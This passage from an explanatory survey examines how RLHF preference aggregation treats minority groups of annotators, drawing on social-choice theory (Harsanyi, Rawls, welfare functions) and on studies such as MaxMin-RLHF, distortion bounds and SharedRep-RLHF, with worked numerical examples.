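Ge and colleagues also consider pairwise majority consistency: if some set of weights can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule must return that ranking. Standard loss-based rules fail this requirement too. Fitting the reward to majority verdicts satisfies it, but any rule that uses only those verdicts and outputs a linear reward must fail unanimity for some population. Their own rule satisfies both requirements by imposing unanimity as a constraint and then applying a version of Copeland's voting rule.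 *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the two properties less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model does.

These theorems prove that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. Developers often train the features along with the weights, which gives the model more freedom, though Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the unanimity failure to richer reward models. Complete unanimity is also rare in practice. For minorities, the mechanism behind the failure matters more than the axiom. A concern that few comparisons involve has little effect on shared parameters, so the model can lose it even when nobody opposes it.

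### A lower bound on what a group loses

Chakraborty and colleagues carry the analysis from the reward model to the policy. Take one group's own reward function and put it into the usual objective, with the KL penalty. The group's alignment gap is the highest value that any policy could reach on this objective minus the value that the policy trained on the pooled reward reaches. For a group with share w, their theorem states that

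alignment gap ≥ C·ε·(1 − w)/λ².

Here ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are, and C collects constants that depend on the features and the policy. The bound is larger for smaller and more distinctive groups. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, because no amount of data removes the gap.

The theorem applies only if ε is positive for some reference group. ε is the distance in choice probabilities between the reference group and the group in question, minus the largest distance from the reference group to any other group. With two groups, ε is the distance between them, so this condition holds whenever they differ.

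If there are three groups, whose members pick A 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, the outer groups each get ε = 0.3 and the middle group gets no bound. A minority also gets no bound if the analyst divides it into two groups with identical preferences, because both are then equally far from the majority.

The proof starts from the bound on the reward parameters, which is proportional to ε(1 − w). Different parameters give different policies, so the group does worse on its own objective. The last step mistakenly inserts ε(1 − w) unsquared, although this gap depends on the square of the distance between the parameters. The argument therefore supports at most a bound with ε²(1 − w)². For ε = 0.5 and w = 0.2, that means a factor of 0.16 instead of 0.40. Correcting the mistake changes the size of the bound but not the direction of either effect.

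The gap does not necessarily grow without limit as optimisation gets stronger, despite the factor 1/λ². C is proportional to the smallest probability that the policy gives to any answer, and this probability shrinks exponentially as λ falls. C is also zero if some of the features are redundant.

The theorem compares the pooled policy with one trained for a single group. It shows that one policy can't be ideal for groups that want different things. This applies to the majority too, with its larger share in place of w. Whether the minority's loss counts as neglect depends on whether a much better alternative was available, as it was in the film-review experiment.

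Chakraborty and colleagues also ran an early test of how a single reward model performs as one group of annotators shrinks. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups, one that preferred answers an elementary-school student could easily understand and one that preferred answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. They varied the ratio of the two groups in the training data and measured how often the reward model agreed with each group's choices.

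| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy occurs between 1:1 and 2:1. At 2:1 the reward model is already slightly less accurate than chance for the minority, and moving to 10:1 lowers that accuracy by only another 7 points. Accuracy for the majority rises little, so the average of the two falls from 0.686 to 0.568.

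The two groups disagreed less often than their instructions suggest. When they disagree on a pair, the model can be right for only one of them, so the two accuracies would add up to 1 if they disagreed on every pair. At a ratio of 1:1 the accuracies add up to 1.37, which implies that the groups agreed on at least 37% of pairs, if both judged the same ones. The test is still a weak guide to real annotators. It dates from 2024, the researchers chose the two instructions to conflict, and the preferences came from a language model following a one-line prompt.

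### How optimisation turns a small lead into nearly every answer

In the A-or-B example, where 80% prefer A by 1 and 20% prefer B by 5, the reward model gives A a lead of 0.35. The exact solution of the training objective turns this lead into odds:

odds of A to B = starting odds × exp(lead/λ).

If the starting model gives both answers equally often and λ = 1, the trained model gives A 59% of the time, the same rate at which people chose it. At λ = 0.1, the exponential factor is the pooled odds raised to the tenth power, so the model gives A about 97% of the time.

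The exact solution also gives each group's alignment gap without the theorem's constants. The gap equals λ·KL(π ‖ π_g), where π is the trained policy and π_g is the policy that optimising for the group's own reward would have produced.

| λ | Share of answers that are A | Gap for a minority member | Gap for a majority member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 2.26 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 3.02 | 0.08 |
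| 0.1 | 97% | 4.84 | 0.02 |

Stronger optimisation more than doubles the minority's gap, while the majority's stays below 0.1. At λ = 0.1, minority members lose almost all of the 5 units by which they prefer B to A.

The same process favours a compromise answer when it has the highest fitted reward. In the three-answer example, the safe answer's fitted reward is only 0.15 higher than the bold one's. If both answers started out equally likely, a policy with λ = 0.1 would still give the safe answer about four times as often, even though 60% of people prefer the bold one. Halpern and colleagues note that, in the ideal case, the answers with the highest Borda scores grow in probability by the largest factor.

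Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. In their example, 51% of labelers prefer one response and 49% the other, and the reward model reflects this split perfectly. Without any penalty for moving away from the starting model, the policy that maximises expected reward gives the first response every time, because sometimes giving the second would lower the average reward.

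How close training comes to this extreme depends on both λ and the lead. A 51–49 split gives a lead of only 0.04. If the model initially gives both answers equally often, the majority's answer rises to 60% of answers at λ = 0.1 and 98% at λ = 0.01. Moderate optimisation therefore preserves near-ties fairly well, but an 80–20 split, with a lead of 1.39, collapses to the majority's answer at a much higher λ.

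The starting model also affects the result. Suppose it already gives A nine times as often as B, perhaps because few texts about college admissions discuss the Pell Grant. With λ = 1 and the same lead of 0.35, the trained model gives A 93% of the time, although people chose it only 59% of the time. Xiao and colleagues argue that the KL penalty passes on the starting model's bias in this way. They also argue that stopping the training early doesn't fully remove the bias, because the objective has the wrong target.

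Chakraborty and colleagues locate the problem in fitting one reward to many people, whereas Xiao and colleagues argue that the bias persists even with an "oracle" reward that fully represents human preferences. The two explanations are compatible, and the A-or-B example contains both problems. Pooling gives A the lead although B has the higher mean utility, and optimisation then turns a 59–41 split into 97–3. The problems need different repairs, because a better reward model would put B ahead, but strong optimisation would then make A rare instead of B.

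Xiao and colleagues measured the mismatch in two models that were small by 2024 standards. They computed the KL divergence between the trained model's answers and the distribution its reward model implies, which would be zero for a perfect match. After standard RLHF, the divergence was 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for OPT-1.3B. A regulariser designed to match the two distributions reduced both figures, but not to zero. These figures measure distance from a reward model rather than from people, so they support the mechanism but don't show that any actual minority lost out.

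Whether a model should reproduce a 51–49 split depends on whether the split reflects disagreement or noise, which the pooled rate can't show. If everyone mildly prefers the first response but often picks the second in haste, a model that matched the split would give people the worse answer about half the time, and always giving the first would be better.

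## The case for a single averaged objective

Defenders of a single objective can accept that disagreement reflects real differences in what people want, rather than noise, and still hold that the best answer is the one with the highest average utility. On this view, a model that always gives that answer is working correctly, even if 49% of people would have picked something else.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

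The best-known argument for this view is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Harsanyi assumed that:

- each person ranks lotteries by expected utility;
- the group also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using some utility function of its own;
- if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

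The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, W = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ, plus a constant.

If each person's expected utility is the same under two lotteries, then by the third assumption the lotteries have the same value for the group. The group's value therefore depends only on the individual expected utilities. When a coin flip decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values under the two, and by the second assumption so is the group's value. The same reasoning applies to mixtures with other odds. Only a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities, plus a constant, satisfies this condition for every mixture.

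The theorem excludes some attractive alternatives, such as Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities together. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The two have the same average utility, but the first has higher Nash welfare. Harsanyi's assumptions lead to the same ranking as the average. If a coin flip decides which half gets 3 and which gets 1, everyone expects 2, so everyone is indifferent between the flip and the answer worth 2 to all. The group must then be indifferent too. If the group also doesn't care which half gets 3, each result of the flip must be as good as the flip itself, and therefore as good as 2 for everyone.

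Harsanyi's setting suits language models because a policy is a lottery over answers. But his theorem does not fix the weights. Making them positive requires the further assumption that the group sides with anyone whose preference nobody opposes, and making them equal requires both impartiality and a common scale for different people's utilities. The theorem also requires utilities that reflect which gambles a person would accept. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on alignment when people's choices differ, cites widely accepted axioms in support of utilitarian aggregation, but notes that its own utilities concern definite outcomes and not lotteries. A Bradley–Terry margin reflects how consistently someone picks one answer over another, which need not agree with the gambles she would accept.

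Harsanyi also had a more intuitive argument, in which an impartial person chooses as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in the group. In the Pell Grant example, where 80% of students prefer answer A by 1 and 20% prefer B by 5, she would choose B, which gives her an expected gain of 0.2 over A. The argument therefore supports the minority here and counts against the reward model, which ranks A first. Because the reward model averages comparisons rather than utilities, it needs a separate defence.

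### What pooled comparisons have in their favour

One defence of pooled comparisons is that they reward broad acceptability, through their link to the Borda count. In Halpern and colleagues' pair, one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and the other is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. If we add a third answer worth 1.5 to everyone, the first beats it for everybody and the second beats it for only half. If people always pick what they prefer and developers sample the three answers equally, the first has a Borda score of 0.67 and the second 0.50. The two have the same mean utility, but the Borda count favours the one that serves everyone equally.

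Pooled comparisons also limit the influence of a small group with extreme preferences. If 1% of users prefer an answer by 100 and the rest oppose it by 1, mean utility favours the 1%, but in pooled comparisons with β = 1 they would prevail only if everyone else opposed it by less than about 0.02. The same limit protects against people who would exaggerate if developers asked them to rate how strong their preferences are.

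In both arguments, the advantage of pooled comparisons is that they depart from mean utility, which is hard to reconcile with Harsanyi's argument. A defender can instead keep mean utility and cap the stakes by putting everyone's utilities between 0 and 1. The 1% can then outweigh the rest only if the rest have an average margin below about 0.01. But the cap also applies to someone who really does have a hundred times as much at stake.

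### When reward learning ranks answers by mean utility

Under some conditions the two kinds of averaging agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues define a person's deviation on an answer as her utility for it minus the population's mean. Their Theorem 3.2 assumes that these deviations are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer. It also assumes that the difference between two deviations has a positive probability of falling close to zero, on either side. Reward learning then ranks answers in order of their mean utilities.

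A person prefers answer a to answer b when the gap in mean utility exceeds ε(b) − ε(a), where ε is that person's deviation from the mean for each answer. Because the deviations are independent and identically distributed, this difference has the same distribution for every pair and is symmetric around zero. The pooled win rate is therefore a single function of the gap in means, equal to one half when the gap is zero and higher when it is positive. An answer with a higher mean does at least as well against every other answer, so it has a higher Borda score.

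The theorem holds even when people disagree a lot. If two answers differ by 0.2 in mean utility and each person's deviations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, 44% of people prefer the worse answer, but the ranking is still correct. This models idiosyncratic taste decently, where knowing that someone likes one answer more than most people do doesn't help predict how they will feel about the next.

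The independence assumption is a poor model of a minority with shared needs. Information about the Pell Grant varies more in value between students than other advice does, and it also violates independence, because a low-income student who values one answer about the grant probably values all of them. The theorem is most reassuring about populations without distinct groups.

A correct ranking is also not enough when training uses a KL penalty. *The Sign Estimator* observes that two utility functions with the same ranking lead to the same policies without the penalty, but generally to different policies with it. With the penalty, the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter too, and Theorem 3.2 doesn't cover those.

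### How far below the best average training can fall

Gölz and colleagues ask what happens in populations that don't meet such conditions. To measure the loss, they divide the highest average utility that any permitted policy could reach by the average utility of the policy that training produces. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across all populations, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that training always achieves the highest possible average utility, while a distortion of 2 means that it might achieve only half. Permitted policies are those within a fixed KL divergence of the starting model, and the researchers show that this limit is equivalent to a KL penalty of a suitable size.

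Their utilities run from 0 to 1, so the choice sharpness β determines how reliably people pick the best possible answer over the worst. Gölz and colleagues suggest that they might get this wrong 1% of the time, which gives β ≈ 4.6. A utility difference of 1 then moves the choice probability from 0.50 to 0.99, a change of 0.49. If the logistic curve stayed as steep as it is at zero, the change would be β/4, or 1.15. The ratio of these two numbers, 2.34, is the most by which comparisons can understate a strong preference relative to a weak one. In general the ratio is

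(β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

If each person contributes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a lower distortion than this. The proof uses a small minority that gets a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from all others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special answer and a tiny utility from each of the others. If that tiny utility is 0.01 and the minority is 2.3% of the population, comparisons between any two answers split exactly 50–50, so no method can pick out the special answer except by luck, even though its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other.

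The two averages are only 0.023 and 0.010, so the worst ratio comes from a case where most people have almost nothing at stake. But the 2.3% who miss out get none of the benefit an answer could give them.

Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats in the pooled comparisons, has exactly this distortion. Its policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility, which would be impossible if that rival's average were more than 2.34 times as high. The guarantee holds for any starting model, KL limit and method of sampling pairs.

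RLHF does worse. Without a KL penalty, it selects the Borda winner, and its distortion lies between roughly β and β²/4 when β is large. At β ≈ 4.6, the formulas give about 3.1 to 5.5. The upper bound includes the factor of 2.34 twice because the Borda winner and the best answer are each compared with random opponents, not with each other.

With a KL penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. Gölz and colleagues' construction has three answers, which could be a full answer, a brief one and a niche one. For β ≈ 4.6, suppose 4% of people get a utility of 1 from the niche answer and 0 from the others. The other 96% get 1 from the full answer, 0.22 from the brief one and 0 from the niche one. Suppose also that 99% of the answers developers sample for comparison are full ones.

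The full answer easily beats both others. Against it, the niche answer wins 4.9% of comparisons, thanks to the minority, and the brief answer wins 4.6%. The brief answer would win 70% of comparisons with the niche one, but these are so rare that they hardly affect the fit. The reward model therefore scores the niche answer slightly above the brief one.

That mistake is harmless if the model can learn to give full answers. But suppose the starting model almost never gives them and splits its answers equally between brief and niche. The example's KL limit of log 2 is just enough to move all the probability from one of these to the other. RLHF moves it to the niche answer, which has an average utility of 0.04, although the brief answer has 0.21. The ratio between these utilities is about 5, and a similar population at β = 10 gives a ratio above 600. But β = 10 means that people pick the worst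 answer over the best only once in about 22,000 comparisons, which is hard to believe of any annotator.

In this example, training gives 4% of people their favourite answer and leaves everyone else, the majority, worse off. High distortion and minority neglect are different failures, and a method can have either one without the other.

RLHF's distortion also depends on how developers pair answers, and it can be arbitrarily large at any β if they don't draw the two answers independently. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by people's choices between two anonymous responses. It fits the same kind of model to those choices as RLHF does, and it samples new and highly ranked language models more often than others.

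### Whether comparisons come from the model being trained

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when developers sample comparisons from the starting model. Haghtalab, one of those colleagues, returned to the question with Oko, Ulichney and others in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), which is more favourable to RLHF. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards, so the learned rewards can't go outside a fixed range. They attribute the exponential result to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives.

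They measure the mismatch with B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the starting model. In what they call a representative regime of KL strength, the distortion is proportional to βB, up to logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant times β, and no method can do better except by lowering the constant.

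The results are compatible because the exponential example requires an enormous mismatch. If the starting model gives full answers with a tiny probability q, training under a KL limit of log 2 can raise their share only to about 0.7/log(1/q). Keeping that share below 1% requires a q of about 10^(−32). The distortion can grow exponentially with β only if full answers stay exponentially rare after training, so log(1/q), and therefore B, must also grow exponentially.

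| Method | Conditions | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | one comparison per person, many answers | at least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | any sampling, any KL limit | about β/2 |
| RLHF | no KL penalty | between about β and β²/4 |
| RLHF | KL penalty, comparisons far from the starting model | can grow exponentially with β |
| RLHF | dependent pairs | no upper limit |
| RLHF with clipped rewards | comparisons sampled from the starting model | at most a constant times β |

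The approximate figures are for large β.

The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes RLHF in the matched case as nearly as useful on average as the best possible model, but the theorem is weaker. A distortion proportional to β could still leave users with less than half of the best possible average utility at β ≈ 4.6. Because the theorem is stated only up to a constant factor, it also can't distinguish RLHF from a method that does twice as well. The theorem does show that diverse preferences alone don't make RLHF's average utility collapse.

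How reassuring this is depends on where developers get their comparisons. The mismatch is small if annotators judge new answers from the model that developers are about to train. It can be large if developers reuse comparisons of other models' answers, and small differences between models add up over a long text. If one model gives every word of a 500-word answer a probability 10% higher than another model does, the log ratio for the whole answer is 48. These bounds describe the worst case, so a bad average is possible when B is large, but not necessarily likely.

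### Minorities under a near-optimal average

A method can have a distortion of 1, the best possible, and still neglect a minority. Suppose 95% of students get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0.9 from answer B, while the other 5% get 0 from A and 1 from B. A has the higher average, 0.95 compared with 0.905, so a method that always gives A has a distortion of 1. Yet the 5% get nothing, although switching to B would lower everyone else's utility by only a tenth. When utilities range from 0 to 1, neglecting 5% of people entirely can't lower the average by more than 0.05. Gölz and colleagues themselves call a high average necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a diverse population.

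A defender of averaging can accept this result. The alternative to A would take 0.1 from each of nineteen students to give 1 to the twentieth, and an impartial person with an equal chance of being any of the twenty would choose A. If the one student's loss is a catastrophe, the defender can say that the measured utilities should be large enough to reflect that, and the average will then take it into account. This is a good reply when utilities are measured well, but it is difficult to combine with a cap at 1, which makes one person's catastrophe count the same as another person's strongest preference, even if that preference is mild.

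Defenders can also point out that a model answers many questions, so someone who loses on one may win on the next. If a random 5% of students were in the minority on each of 100 questions, most students would lose about five times. If the same 5% were in the minority every time, they would lose all 100 times. Low-income students are closer to the second case on questions that involve money.

The other reply is to add a side constraint, such as a minimum utility for every group, and maximise the average subject to it. With a minimum of 0.3 in the example, the best policy gives B 30% of the time. The minority's utility rises from 0 to 0.3 and the majority's falls from 1 to 0.97. The average drops from 0.95 to 0.9365, which is a small loss for a result that most people would consider fair.

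But a defender who adopts the floor can no longer rely on Harsanyi's theorem for the whole objective. The theorem assumes that the group ranks lotteries by expected utility, and such a group never prefers a mixture of two answers to both answers alone. The floor makes a mixture of A and B better than either. Someone also has to decide which groups get a floor and how high to set it. Enforcing the floor requires an estimate of each group's utility, which developers can't get from a pool of anonymous comparisons without further assumptions.

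## The case for protecting the worst-off group

A max-min objective selects the policy that makes the lowest group utility as high as possible, so it doesn't need a preset level as a floor does. In the student example, 95% of students get 1 from answer A and 0.9 from B, while the other 5% get 0 from A and 1 from B. The max-min policy gives A about 9% of the time and B otherwise, so every student has an expected utility of about 0.91. The average is only slightly lower than the 0.95 from always giving A.

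John Rawls gave the best-known argument for this priority in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Like Harsanyi, he imagined a person choosing principles for her society without knowing who she would be in it, but he denied that she has any basis for assuming equal odds of being in each position. Since she chooses once, for a whole life, and some positions would be intolerable, he thought she would choose principles that make the worst position as good as possible. His difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. He also argued that people must be able to keep to the principles wherever they end up, and that it is hard to accept a lifelong loss just because others gain more.

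The argument applies best to minority neglect when the same people keep losing. But Rawls meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, and he measured advantage by goods such as income and opportunity, not by satisfaction. Chakraborty and colleagues start from the egalitarian rule, a simpler principle they take from the economist Amartya Sen, under which society should maximise the minimum utility of all individuals. Their method applies the rule to groups, which protects individuals less because a group's average utility can be high even when some members get nothing.

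### From the sum to the minimum

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, place the average and the minimum in a single family of welfare functions. If M groups get positive utilities v₁, …, v_M, then

W_α = ((v₁^α + … + v_M^α)/M)^(1/α), with α at most 1.

At α = 1, this is the average. As α approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies by the product of the utilities (Nash welfare). As α falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the minimum.

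Jensen's inequality explains why a lower α penalises unequal utilities. The utilities (2, 2) and (3, 1) both add up to 4, but their products are 4 and 3. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, and because the logarithm is concave, the average of the logs can't exceed the log of the average. For (3, 1), the average log is 0.55 and the log of the average is 0.69, so the penalty for inequality is 0.14. For (2, 2), the penalty is zero. W_α is 2 for (2, 2) whatever α is, but for (3, 1) it falls from 2 under the average to 1.73 under the product and 1 under the minimum.

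Maximising the minimum utility ignores gains to anyone above the minimum, so utilities of (1, 1) and (1, 5) tie. Unless developers break such ties in favour of the better-off groups, a max-min policy may not be Pareto efficient, meaning that another policy could help one group without hurting any other. Maximising the product of utilities always gives a Pareto efficient policy.

### Who counts as worst off

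In the A-or-B example, 80% of students prefer A by a margin of 1, and 20% prefer B, the answer about the Pell Grant, by a margin of 5. These margins don't measure how well off anyone is, so a welfare function also needs a zero point. Suppose each group gets 0 from the answer it likes less. A policy that gives A with probability p is worth p to a majority student and 5(1 − p) to a minority student. If we count the two groups equally, the best policies are as follows.

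| α | Objective | A's share of answers | Majority's utility | Minority's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | average | 0% | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | between average and product | 17% | 0.17 | 4.17 |
| 0 | product | 50% | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 69% | 0.69 | 1.55 |
| −∞ | minimum | 83% | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The more an objective favours the worst-off group, the less often low-income students hear about the grant. Max-min gives A with probability 5/6. A majority student can get at most 1, so under most policies the majority is the worse-off group even though it has little at stake, and max-min favours it.

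A different zero point reverses the result. If each group gets 0 from its favourite answer and a negative utility from the other, the majority's utility is −(1 − p) and the minority's is −5p. These are equal at p = 1/6, so max-min now gives the grant answer five times out of six. Rescaling each group's utilities to run from 0 to 1 instead makes max-min give A half the time. The margins are the same in all three cases. Counting losses seems closer to what makes the Pell Grant case troubling, but that judgement comes from knowing what it means to be unable to pay for college, and comparisons don't record that.

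The product is less sensitive to scale, since multiplying one group's utilities by ten doesn't change the best p, but it depends on the zero point. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward to keep the product well defined, and they warn that a different constant can lead to a different best policy. In the table's example, adding 1 to every utility lowers A's share under the product from 50% to 10%, and adding 1.25 or more lowers it to zero, the same as under the average. Counting people instead of groups, with weights of 80% and 20%, raises A's share under the product from 50% to 80%. Such weighting doesn't affect the minimum.

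Because max-min ignores group size, it gives a small group something close to a veto. Suppose 1% of users get a utility of 0.10 from answer C and 0.05 from answer D, while everyone else gets 0.2 from C and 1 from D. Max-min always chooses C, which takes 0.8 from each of ninety-nine people to give 0.05 to one. Harsanyi raised objections of this kind against Rawls. Maximizing the product of the groups' utilities, with equal weight for each group, chooses C only an eighth of the time. If the groups are weighted by population, it never chooses C.

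If one counts only gains over the starting model and two groups want opposite things, every change hurts one group and is vetoed, so the starting model stays in place. Rawls partly answers this problem by measuring advantage as access to important goods, which gives people no special claim merely for being hard to please. A developer could follow him by asking whether an answer gave users the information they needed. But somebody would then have to decide what people need, and preference data was appealing partly because it avoided that decision.

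### Training for the lowest-scoring group

Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, keeps a separate reward model for each group. It works as follows:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all her choices taken together.
3. Refit each reward model on its own annotators' choices with the usual logistic loss, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
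4. Compute each group's average reward under the current policy and find the lowest.
5. Update the policy towards that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty, and return to step 4.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between guessing a hidden label and refitting a model to the guesses. The annotators don't have to state their group, but the data must show which choices came from the same person.

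The result of step 4 depends on the zero point of each group's reward scale, which is arbitrary. The logistic loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model leaves its fit unchanged but can still change which group has the lowest average. Consider the A-or-B example with λ = 1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often. If each group's less-liked answer scores 0, the majority has the lowest average even under the policy that suits it best, which gives A 73% of the time. Max-min training therefore settles on that policy, which is further from the minority's wishes than the 59% that ordinary RLHF produces. If each group's favourite answer scores 0 instead, max-min training gives A 17% of the time. Developers who use the method therefore need to choose each group's zero point deliberately.

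In the film-review experiment, MaxMin-RLHF trained the model to write short, positive reviews, which could please both groups. A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and three pairs of groups with opposing preferences, all simulated with GPT-4. Step 2 sorted every user into the right group after four rounds, although the researchers had supplied the correct number of groups. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's on 50 prompts. The figures below are averages across the three pairs.

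| Training | Win rate for group 1 | Win rate for group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, groups 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, groups 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Training with a single reward on a 10:1 split left the minority worse off than the original model did. MaxMin-RLHF did about 12 points better for that group without hurting the majority, but much of the difference may come from the data. Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even split of users for the clustering step, so the fairest comparison is with the single reward trained at 1:1. MaxMin-RLHF's advantage there is about 4 points, and with only 50 prompts, chance alone typically moves a single win rate by 7. The experiment supports keeping groups separate but gives little evidence of how MaxMin-RLHF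 performs when the minority is scarce in the data.

### When the worst-off group is also small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested that case. Each group's reward model is trained only on that group's comparisons, and the bound on its error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. A group that supplies 1% of the data has a bound ten times as large as it would if it supplied all the data. A max-min objective can't do much for a group if the estimate of what the group wants is poor. In their version of the film-review experiment, the minority needed about 20% of the data before MaxMin-RLHF brought it near parity with the majority.

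Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups have many values in common. It learns a small set of shared features from everyone's comparisons and gives each group its own weights on those features. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods with simulated groups. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority put 70% of its weight on positive tone and 30% on brevity. In a task with school mathematics problems, both groups put 20% of their weight on correct answers. The majority put the rest on brevity and the minority on detailed, step-by-step explanation. The table gives the minority's average score.

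| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing features helped whenever the minority supplied 10% of the data or less. In the mathematics task, separate reward models did better when the minority supplied 15% or 20%, probably because the groups had little in common and the minority had enough data of its own. Neither method came close to max-min training on the true rewards, which scored 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics.

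The theory in *SharedRep-RLHF* promises more than sharing can deliver. It bounds every group's error by the size of the whole dataset, but if a group supplied no comparisons, nothing in the data would reveal its weights. Zhong and colleagues analyse a similar model and get a more believable bound. With n comparisons from each group, d features and r shared directions, the error is at most proportional to

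√[(r² + d·r²·log(d)/M + log(M/δ))/n],

where δ is the chance that the bound fails. The middle term shrinks as the number of groups M grows, because more groups help to pin down the shared directions. The r² term doesn't shrink, since each group's own weights have to come from its own n comparisons. With 1,000 features, three shared directions and 1,000 groups, the first two terms add up to about 71, whereas separate fits would have 1,000 in their place. The saving is large, but a group with very few comparisons still gets a poor estimate.

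Zhong and colleagues then choose the policy pessimistically, judging each candidate by the least favourable rewards that the data still allow, so a policy can't be chosen merely because its rewards were overestimated by chance. They prove that, as the data grow, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks at the same rate whether the aim is to maximise the average, the product or the minimum. Protecting the worst-off group therefore needn't require more data than maximising the average.

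Mukherjee and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion, which includes an extra penalty for finding out which group is worst off. That penalty seems avoidable, because when two groups are nearly tied, mistaking one for the other hardly lowers the minimum. In their proof, they also identify the worst-off group as the one whose ideal policy is the most random. This is not true in general, because adding a constant to a group's rewards changes how well off it is without changing its ideal policy.

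The guarantees in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* hold only if the data cover the answers that the best policy would give, developers know each person's group, and nobody misreports. They are also limited to comparisons among policies that always give the same answer to the same prompt, which affects the main example. Half the population values three answers at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons rank the three equally, while maximizing either the product or the minimum of the two halves' values selects the middle answer. But a coin flip between the other two answers also gives each half an expected value of 0.5, so the middle answer wins only because coin flips are excluded. People who object to the coin flip must care about what each person actually receives, not just its expected value.

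In a simulation with 24 groups in three clusters, Zhong and colleagues' method had a smaller shortfall in Nash welfare than separate or pooled estimates at every sample size. Weighting the groups equally in the pooled data didn't close the gap, because a single reward still had to represent three conflicting clusters.

Another remedy is to collect more of the scarce data. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a welfare function to decide which types of users to collect it from. It measures how well the available feedback represents each type and spends the budget for human labels where that raises welfare most. Its guarantee takes the estimates of each type's likely gain as given, but those estimates are hardest to make for the people developers know least about.

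### Guarding against the worst case

A max-min policy is also the best policy for some weighted average of the groups, with weights determined during training. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) uses this idea to build a version of DPO for known groups. It trains the policy to minimize the largest group loss by putting more weight on groups with a high loss. This avoids fitting separate reward models. But the logistic loss measures how predictable a group's choices are, not how well off its members are. If one group picks its favourite 90% of the time, its loss can fall to 0.33, while a group that chooses at random can't get below 0.69. The method may therefore give extra weight to people who barely care which response they get, which helps nobody.

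Distributionally robust optimisation can protect groups that nobody has labelled. One version minimises the average loss of the worst-served fifth of people, whoever they are. No group that makes up at least a fifth of the population can have a higher average loss than that. In the example of the students who want either 0 or 10 sentences about financial aid, with squared loss, the worst-served fifth is the minority when the answer has fewer than 5 sentences and comes from the majority when it has more. The best answer by this measure therefore has 5 sentences, instead of the 2 that minimise the overall average loss, and finding it doesn't require any student to reveal her income.

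*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) developed a method of this kind before RLHF was applied to language models. It addressed a feedback loop in which poorly served users leave, so the next round of training has fewer of them to learn from. If the minority in the example shrank from 20% to 10%, the answer that minimises average loss would drop from 2 sentences to 1, and each remaining member's loss would rise from 64 to 81.

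The method doesn't distinguish neglected people from people with extreme preferences. When 1% of students want 1,000 sentences and the rest want none, it raises the length of the best answer from 10 sentences to 50. Comparisons add another problem, because a surprising choice has a high loss whether it came from a minority member or an annotator who clicked the wrong button.

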